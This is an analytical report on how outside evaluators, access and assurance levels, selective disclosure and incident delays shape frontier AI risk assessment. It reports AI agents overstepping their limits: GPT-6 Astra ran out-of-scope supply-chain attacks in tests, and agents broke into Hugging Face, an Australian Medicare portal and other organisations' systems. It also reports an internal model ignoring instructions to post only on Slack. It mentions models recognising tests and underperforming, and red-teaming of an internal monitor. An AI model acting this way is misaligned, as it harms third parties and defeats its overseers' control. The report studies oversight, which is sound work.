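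The records give little or no warning of advances that need no new buildings. Hürriyet Daily News cites an Epoch estimate that open models trail closed ones by only about four months on average. Several of the best open models come from Chinese companies, and US export controls restrict those companies' access to advanced chips. A better training method, or a better harness for an existing model, could also improve capabilities without any change in a permit, a satellite image or a quarterly report.

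## How much do outside evaluators add when developers control their access?

Outside evaluators add the most when they find a capability. If a tester gets a model to break into a simulated network, the model can do it, even if the developer gave the tester little access. A test that finds no such capability is weaker evidence when access is limited, because the tester may have lacked the time, the model version or the information needed to bring it out. As of December 2026, developers still set most of the terms of access, though Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outsiders more access since September.

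Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous skill. If the model has the skill, a tester with good access would find it 90% of the time, and a tester with poor access would find it 40% of the time. If the tester finds nothing, the probability that the model has the skill falls to 9% with good access but only to 38% with poor access.

### What each kind of evaluator checks

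*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or company, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. In an audit, a qualified outsider systematically examines a company's records, technology and claims, and this can involve both evaluation and verification.

| What the outsider does | Example | Claim checked | What stays unchecked |
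| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs a public benchmark | Epoch AI's runs of GPQA Diamond | The public model gets roughly the published score | Unreleased models and versions without safeguards |
| Tests a model before release | AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra | This version can do the task in this set-up | Whether the released version behaves the same way |
| Reviews a company's reasoning | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | The conclusion follows from the evidence | Whether the company supplied all the relevant evidence |
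| Audits a company's practices | The annual audits Illinois will require from 2028 | The company does what it claims to do | Anything outside the agreed scope |

A reviewer can find a bad argument without running any tests, as METR did with Anthropic's February risk report. But the reviewer depends on the company for evidence. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In its review of the February report, METR says it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

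One of the closest things to an audit so far took place at OpenAI, where a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal agents for misbehaviour. METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. This is good evidence about the monitor, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff respond properly to its alerts.

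### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access for outside testers, each adding to the one before. The last row of the table is an inference from what testers at that level cannot see.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
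| Model | Questions and answers, with the model's written reasoning; versions without safety training; safeguards off if needed | Further training of the model; the probabilities behind its answers | Full access to its internal calculations |
| Company's own test results | Statements about what the tests found | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
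| What a tester could miss | Rare behaviour; skills that appear only after more training | Deliberate underperformance that only the model's internals would reveal | Changes after the test; how the company uses the model |

Access to a model's token probabilities helps testers measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 500 attempts has a 61% chance of never seeing it. With the probability of each token, the tester can calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear.

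Charnock and colleagues consider Level 1 the minimum under the EU's Code of Practice, which treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had longer with Claude Opus 5.5, but its ten business days were still half the Code's figure. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they mostly find obvious problems.

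Longer testing can reverse an evaluator's conclusion. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers could not use them. After more analysis, CAISI combined the flaws into an attack that worked about half the time.

Developers have reasons to limit access. Someone who sees a model's probabilities may be able to infer details of its design, and a version without safety training is dangerous if it leaks. Charnock and colleagues think existing safeguards, such as controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements, make Level 2 access feasible now. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator with Level 3 access to a closed model's internals, although they relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements.

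A long test also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model during it. ARC, the organisation from which METR grew, faced this problem with GPT-4. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, ARC stated that it would need to test the final version, and do its own further training, before anyone could reliably judge the released model's dangerous capabilities. The problem persists. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI said AISI's Zero Energy result for GPT-6.2 Astra came from a pre-release version.

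### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much a reader must still take on trust after an audit, whereas access levels describe what a tester receives.

At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess one system, so they could miss a false statement by the company or a more dangerous model that it uses only internally. At AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and look at risks across the whole company. A company that deliberately hid evidence could still deceive these auditors.

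AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Auditors would check more for themselves at AAL-3, but they could rule out significant deception only at AAL-4. Even then, the auditor and the company might both trust the same faulty test. An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

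Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that sell or carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would probably benefit if auditing became standard. But their central argument does not depend on that interest. Even a thorough test of one model cannot show whether the company protects its weights from theft or ignores its own safety staff.

### What AISI's tests established

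AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview when it ran the model on The Last Ones in April 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, but its reliability is very uncertain, as the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 7% to 65%. AISI found that results were still improving at the token limit, so a larger budget would probably have helped. It also warned that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

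*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that, a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same exercise in six of ten attempts. Two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time by chance. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not, so it probably was more capable. A reader who relied on the April result would have underestimated the model within weeks.

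In September, before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested what the model would do without permission. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the results. AISI gave the model a security task in a simulation and switched off the classifiers, separate programs that normally block harmful cyber activity. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the task in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did.

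Both percentages are consistent with 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If AISI ran each model 48 times, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, so some of the attacks are weaker evidence that it ignores limits. But when AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked targets outside it.

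According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation. A model that thinks nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid, so the 29.2% is a poor estimate of what would happen outside the simulation. AISI concluded only that the model could possibly attempt such attacks in the real world. It also noted that it had built the test from earlier incidents, and that how to find new kinds of failure remains unsolved.

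Removing safeguards for a test can cause harm. In an earlier exercise, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. OpenAI explains that AISI had turned on internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, but had not told them exactly how they could use it. According to Mathur, AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which is safer but takes away tools that a real attacker would have.

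### Testing without permission

Evaluators don't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model after release, as CAISI and AISI did with Kimi K3. In a separate study, AISI found that two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

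Testers of an open-weight model can inspect its internals and train it further, which would count as Level 3 access to the model itself. But they may know very little about how the developer trained it or the results of the developer's own tests, so they could have less information than testers with Level 1 access. They also start too late to influence the release, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

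### Who pays, who edits and who may talk

METR does not accept payment for assessing developers' risks, but it does accept model access and free tokens from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies that could later refuse it access. Private testers have similar relationships with developers. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing, but also reports a sharp rise in the model's hacking ability and no success on the hardest challenges. Readers have little way to check whether Irregular softened its findings, though the thanks are not evidence that it did.

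Evaluators can have much closer commercial ties to developers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Excluding firms that do would make it harder to find enough staff, because most independent evaluators are small non-profits.

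A company's influence over publication can matter more than payment. If it can block unfavourable reports, a favourable one is weaker evidence, because readers don't know how many others it blocked. Delay is a milder form of control. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the company misjudged a risk, because publishing that finding doesn't help attackers.

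Evaluators can reduce the problem by describing what companies removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. Readers therefore have to trust METR, rather than all four companies, about whether important material was removed.

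Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them, because staff can point them to problems that no document mentions. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni's claim that former colleagues are now afraid to speak is a concern whatever the reason for the dismissals.

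Staff who move between developers and evaluators create a different conflict of interest. They know where to look for problems, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, and standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

### Have Anthropic and OpenAI kept their September pledges?

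In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By December, Anthropic had come closer than OpenAI to keeping its promise.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes an arrangement announced in October. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It gave up the right to block METR's publications and can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

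These terms apply only to the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, and METR is so far the only evaluator in it. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November review, which is a reason for caution. If the new terms applied to that review, their narrow categories can still allow extensive redaction.

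Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up and that something will go unreviewed. Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week. Even if each researcher did nothing but read 50 of them every working day, the team would cover only 1.5%.

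METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had the same difficulty. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI, which had first offered two days. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team acknowledged that it had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents with significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' outputs often lacked key details or were wrong. The investigation is therefore better evidence for what the team found than for the absence of anything else.

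OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.
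- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it finds.

OpenAI says the assessors will receive some of the resources its researchers use, including source code and training data. This is much more access than an ordinary pre-release test involves, but it has substantial limits. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons. OpenAI also says METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

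NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who consider the programme far short of what Altman promised. Head Topics, which reposted the story, quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

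*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. That is the best reading of the published terms, because an employee who needed approval to talk to colleagues would not have normal employee access. The agreements may still satisfy the White House accord that OpenAI signed in late September, which calls only for independent assessment of its safety controls.

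### Access that a developer cannot refuse

All these arrangements are voluntary, so a company could end them after an unwelcome report. Regulators have a stronger position because Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission, when it evaluates a model, request access to the model through a technical interface or to its source code. The Commission needs people who can design and run difficult tests to use this power well, and METR already gives the AI Office technical assistance.

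New York's evaluation centre at Binghamton University has no track record yet, because the state's law is not in force. If the centre can test only models that any customer can buy, it will have less access than AISI gets through voluntary agreements. To check a developer's claim that an unreleased model is safe, the centre would need access to that model with the safeguards off, and enough time to test it.

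## What stays unseen when developers choose what to disclose?

Developers can keep their most capable models, their unsuccessful experiments and some of their worst incidents out of public view. Outsiders can infer little from a company's silence about a dangerous capability, although simple economic theory suggests they could treat it as an admission. The company may have bad news, no news or an ordinary reason for discretion. In three of the four 2026 incidents compared below, someone other than the developer told the public first.

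### When silence gives a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why firms might voluntarily reveal everything. Suppose each firm knows the quality of its product and can prove it at no cost. Quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and customers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every firm stayed silent, customers would pay 0.5, so any firm above 0.5 would gain by disclosing. Customers would then expect the silent firms to average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would disclose too. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain.

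Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose it costs 0.1, and that firms below some quality t stay silent. Customers will pay t/2 for a silent firm's product. A firm of quality t can get t − 0.1 by disclosing, so it will be indifferent when:

t − 0.1 = t/2, which gives t = 0.2

A firm whose product is worth 0.3 gets 0.2 by disclosing and 0.1 by staying silent, so it discloses. A firm whose product is worth 0.15 would get only 0.05 by disclosing, so it stays silent. Customers know that silent firms' products are worth 0.1 on average, but they can't tell a product worth 0.02 from one worth 0.18.

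Ronald Dye found another obstacle in 1985. Suppose disclosure is free again, but a quarter of firms have never measured their quality and cannot prove that they haven't. These firms average 0.5, so silence looks less damning, and firms with bad news can hide among them. In this example, informed firms below one third stay silent:

value of silence = (0.25 × 1/2 + 0.75 × 1/3 × 1/6) / (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3) = 1/3

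Half of the silent firms are withholding bad results, and the other half never measured their quality. If half of all firms had never measured their quality, the disclosure threshold would rise to 0.41.

### Which news do AI developers hold back?

Both obstacles exist in AI. Disclosure can reveal a developer's trade secrets, lead to lawsuits or delay a release. Outsiders also can't tell whether a developer has looked for a problem. The developer may benefit from this uncertainty, which gives it a reason not to look very hard.

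Selective disclosure biases the evidence differently for different claims. Developers attract customers and investors by advertising useful capabilities, and they are known to run popular coding benchmarks, whose scores are easy to publish. A missing score is therefore fairly good evidence of a poor result. But if a company publishes nothing about whether an internal model could help make a biological weapon, it may have found a danger, run no test or decided that the subject is too sensitive.

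Developers don't always play down dangerous capabilities, because some are also good advertising. Hacking skill appeals to companies that want to find flaws in their own networks, and a warning that a model is very powerful may attract investors. Developers have more reason to play down news that includes their own mistakes, such as letting a model break into someone else's computers.

### Models that the public cannot use

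OpenAI's mathematical results show how public scores can lag behind internal systems. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts written by a model that it had neither released nor named, so no public leaderboard could have reflected the model's results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that OpenAI had expanded its evaluations because its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated, and had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had claimed in September to have solved more than 100 open problems, without identifying them.

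The manuscripts don't provide a success rate. OpenAI sorted them into 372 families of related results, equivalent to about 9% of the problems, but published only what it considered significant. The model may have solved many lesser problems, and some published proofs may be wrong. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results also existed in Lean, so a computer could check them.

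Mathematical results are unusually easy for outsiders to check because they can verify a proof without access to the model, but they can't verify how the model found it. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises people to treat such claims as unverified until they can replicate them with the released model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The correct proofs are strong evidence that OpenAI can produce new mathematics with this model, weaker evidence of what the model does without human help, and almost no evidence of its skill in hacking or biology.

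Internal deployment can also expose bad behaviour long before customers get a model. Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model designed to work alone for long periods had produced another result, the disproof of one of Paul Erdős's conjectures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) later revealed that this model had misbehaved during internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. In one case, it posted its work on a public website after OpenAI had told it to use only the company's Slack. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then let some staff use the model again.

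Outsiders had seen part of this without knowing the explanation. The model had posted an entry to a public contest for training small language models, and other contestants built on its method even though OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry.

OpenAI also reported no serious attempts to get round its safeguards in the several weeks since access had resumed. It published this on 20 July, the day it realised that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Both can be true, because the attack came from a separate evaluation. But the statement covered only one model in one setting, and readers could not know what was happening elsewhere in the company.

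### Tests, training runs and small developers

A developer can mislead readers without making a false statement by publishing only some of its tests. Suppose a model has a dangerous skill and each test has a 50% chance of finding it. If the developer ran five tests, all five would miss the skill only 3% of the time. If it ran ten, at least five would miss it 62% of the time, and the developer could publish only five that missed. Readers need to know how many tests the developer ran, as well as the results in its system card.

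Abandoned training runs are even harder to see. Public data mostly cover models that companies thought worth releasing, so an analyst who relies on them may overestimate how reliably more computing power produces a better model. A training run abandoned because the model seemed too dangerous might leave no public trace, although regulators would want to know about it more than almost any other.

The laws in California, New York and the EU also leave out some developers through their thresholds for computing power or revenue. As training methods improve, a dangerous model could need too little computing power to reach the thresholds. OpenAI apparently needed less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. A small group that modifies an open-weight model may also escape most of the duties.

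After release, a developer may also add tools, raise the limit on reasoning or weaken a safeguard without changing the model's name. A new harness alone can greatly change a score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, so a system card can end up describing a product poorly even when the underlying model is the same.

### How long did the public wait?

The time between an incident and its publication includes the time the developer takes to notice it, decide whom to tell and decide whether to make it public. The table compares four incidents from 2026 in which AI agents got into other organisations' systems without permission.

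| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Notice to authorities | Publication | Who told the public first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | Yes, but no public date | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |
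| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | By late July | Anthropic told the EU before going public | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9 or 11 July to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI told the EU before going public | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |

The Medicare dates are the best documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* takes them from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November at a senator's request. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent got into a government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found out within 54 days, during a review of "billions" of agent runs, then took at least another 29 days to email the agency responsible. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients'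 records.

The Australian government added to the delay. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, because they checked that inbox once a day. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, took the portal offline that evening and informed the prime minister's office on the 19th. One official planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Keeping quiet was sensible while attackers could still use the flaw, but there was much less reason to do so once the portal was offline.

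Google probably disclosed its case later than Anthropic by choice more than for lack of information. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular, the outside company running the tests, told all the affected developers in late July. Anthropic went public on 30 July, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google waited another seven weeks and confirmed its case only after questions from The Wall Street Journal, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*.

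Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* gives Google's reasons, which were that the model had stopped when it identified the companies as real and that it had done no harm. Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company rewards people who report security flaws. The comparison is weak because those companies have agreed to let people look for flaws. Harm is also the wrong test for capability monitoring, since a harmless break-in can reveal as much about a model's abilities as a harmful one.

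In the Hugging Face case, it is hard to determine when OpenAI "knew". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July, while other accounts say it began on 11 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an AI agent but did not know whose agent it was. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day but linked the attack to its own models only on 20 July, when it asked the company to cancel some stolen credentials. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July.

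Disclosure delays calculated from known incidents are probably too short, because the incidents that take longest to disclose are not yet public. Suppose that companies have ten incidents a month for six months, and disclose half of them after one month and half after a year. An analyst who checks a month after the period ends will see 30 of the 60 incidents and calculate an average delay of one month, when the true average is six and a half months.

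### OpenAI's promise to report sooner

OpenAI set itself deadlines on 16 September, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six earlier cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI wrote that it had observed all six cases in the previous six months. The oldest dated from October 2025, so OpenAI may have taken more than four months to notice it.

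Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety staff decide how to handle it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI intends to publish ready cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, take longer, so the incidents that matter most to outsiders have the loosest deadline. OpenAI confirmed that the Hugging Face attack would have been one of these complex cases, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

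The Medicare case was missing from the six reports, although OpenAI had known about it for at least a month. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests that OpenAI was slow to disclose it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he also said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. That review could uncover more old cases, so a rise in reported incidents this winter may not mean that agents are behaving worse.

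### What do the incidents reveal about capability?

Real intrusions avoid one weakness of laboratory tests because the targets are genuine, but they are still uneven evidence of skill. Sabin reports that Gemini used basic methods, and Kwon described the Australian breaches as "not super sophisticated". These cases are better evidence that agents will exceed their instructions, and that some public systems are poorly protected, than that the models are expert hackers.

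The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence, because the agents got through the defences of a technology company. Fortune reports that they took 17,600 actions, most of which failed. A human attacker with the same failure rate might have given up, so patience and speed may have mattered as much as skill. Analysts also can't work out how often models would succeed, because nobody has published how many similar attempts failed.

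An incident can be hard to connect to a developer's earlier claims. Google did not say which version of Gemini was involved, only that it was not the latest, so outsiders can't check whether Google had assessed that version as incapable of such an attack.

### Who finds what developers leave out?

When affected organisations notice an attack, they are the fastest source of information about it. Hugging Face went public three days after the attack ended, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But Services Australia learned of its breach only from OpenAI's email, nearly three months after it happened. Victims with poor security are therefore less likely to appear in the record than those with good security, even though agents may break into their systems more often.

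Journalists found cases that the developers had decided not to publish. Besides the Gemini incidents, they revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring. OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. OpenAI later said that it had not considered this a security incident and had already reported similar behaviour. However, reporters can investigate only a few leads, and they may prefer dramatic stories to routine failures that reveal more about how often models misbehave.

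Employees are best placed to know about unreported tests and abandoned training runs. California's SB 53 bans developers from retaliating against staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The ban on retaliation does not cover staff who take the same information to a newspaper or an outside evaluator.

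Incident databases make these reports easier to find and compare. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on press coverage and submissions from the public, while the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects news articles automatically. Neither can include a case that nobody has revealed, and both will record more cases when newspapers cover AI more, even if incidents are no more common.

Two separate lists could provide a rough estimate of what is missing. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and checking how many turn up in a second catch. If developers had disclosed ten incidents, journalists had found six by themselves and three were on both lists, the estimated total would be:

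10 × 6 / 3 = 20

The two lists contain 13 different incidents, so an estimated total of 20 would leave seven unseen. The estimate assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. But large incidents are more likely to be on both, and companies sometimes confirm a case because a reporter has found it. Both effects increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate, so the true total would probably be higher than 20.

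### Should developers have to disclose more?

An early public report can direct attackers to a flaw that nobody has fixed. This is the best argument for delaying publication, and it is also a reason to tell the affected organisation first, and quickly. Australia's portal was still vulnerable in August, so publication then could have put it at risk. If OpenAI had emailed Services Australia that month, the agency could have closed the portal weeks earlier and the public could have learned about it sooner.

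Details of an attack may also help criminals, but monitors mainly need to know which model was involved, what kind of system it got into, when the developer noticed, and whether earlier tests had suggested the model could do it.

The concern that rivals will imitate is harder to dismiss. If a company announces that an unreleased model has a surprising new ability, competitors learn that the goal is achievable and may hurry to reach it, even if they learn nothing about the method. Some safety researchers would regard that rush as a harm in itself. OpenAI accepted this risk when it published its mathematics results, which suggests that developers can accept it when the news is good. For dangerous capabilities, a confidential report to a regulator would avoid most of the problem, though the public would still depend on the regulator to act.

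Disclosure can also put honest developers at a disadvantage, because one that searches its records thoroughly and publishes everything will look worse than one that never searches. OpenAI warned that its six reports were not evidence of how often its models misbehave, and Fried and Sabin quote Kai Chen, a research lead there, as saying that the industry has no common disclosure standards. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. A shared rule would place a similar burden on every company, but it would have to include a duty to search, or developers could still benefit from not knowing about incidents. Companies would also need to report how many runs they had searched. Six incidents in a billion runs would imply a far lower rate than two in a thousand, but a reader who saw only the number of incidents would conclude the opposite.

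## How should benchmarks, company reports and filings be weighed in a risk assessment?

The weight of a piece of evidence depends on the claim being assessed, so no fixed ranking of sources works. An independent benchmark run is the best evidence that one model outscores another, but a developer's own tests, if the model fails them, may be better evidence that it lacks a dangerous skill. Securities filings carry some of the heaviest penalties for false statements, but they contain almost nothing about what a model can do. An assessor therefore has to choose the claim before comparing sources, then judge how much each source should change the estimate and whether some sources merely repeat others.

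### Four claims

| Claim | Best evidence | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model leads a benchmark | One independent tester runs all the leading models in the same harness, with enough repeats to rule out luck | Whether the lead extends to other tasks |
| A model has a dangerous capability | Success at a realistic task, with a record of the run that rules out shortcuts | How often the model would succeed elsewhere |
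| A model lacks a dangerous capability | Repeated failure at necessary steps, despite good elicitation, full access and plenty of time | Better harnesses and further training |
| A model raises real-world risk | A trial comparing people with and without the model, or well-documented incidents | Newer models, more skilled users and changes in defences |

When a model succeeds at a task, it matters little who ran the test if outsiders can check the record. Showing that a model lacks a capability takes many failed attempts, and the developer usually has the most of these because it has run the most tests. The developer also has the most to gain from finding that the capability is absent. The strongest evidence that a model lacks a capability therefore comes from an outsider who has seen all of the developer's tests, including the unpublished ones, and has run additional tests.

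It has also become harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model can hide a skill by underperforming on a test, but it can't fake a working attack if the testers check how it produced the attack.

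### How far should one piece of evidence move an estimate?

A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing some evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it. An assessor starts with the odds that the claim is true and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into a defended network, which means odds of 1 to 4. An independent tester then reports that the model did it. Suppose such a test gives a positive result for 80% of models with the skill and, because of leaked answers or faulty grading, for 20% of models without it. The ratio of these two rates is 4, so the report raises the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

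The company now has to decide what to tell the public. For each option, the table shows an assumed rate at which companies would choose it and the probability that an assessor starting from 50% should reach.

| Company's response | If the model has the skill | If it lacks the skill | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admits the skill | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
| Denies it | 42% | 70% | 0.6 | 37.5% |
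| Stays silent | 28% | 25% | 1.12 | 53% |

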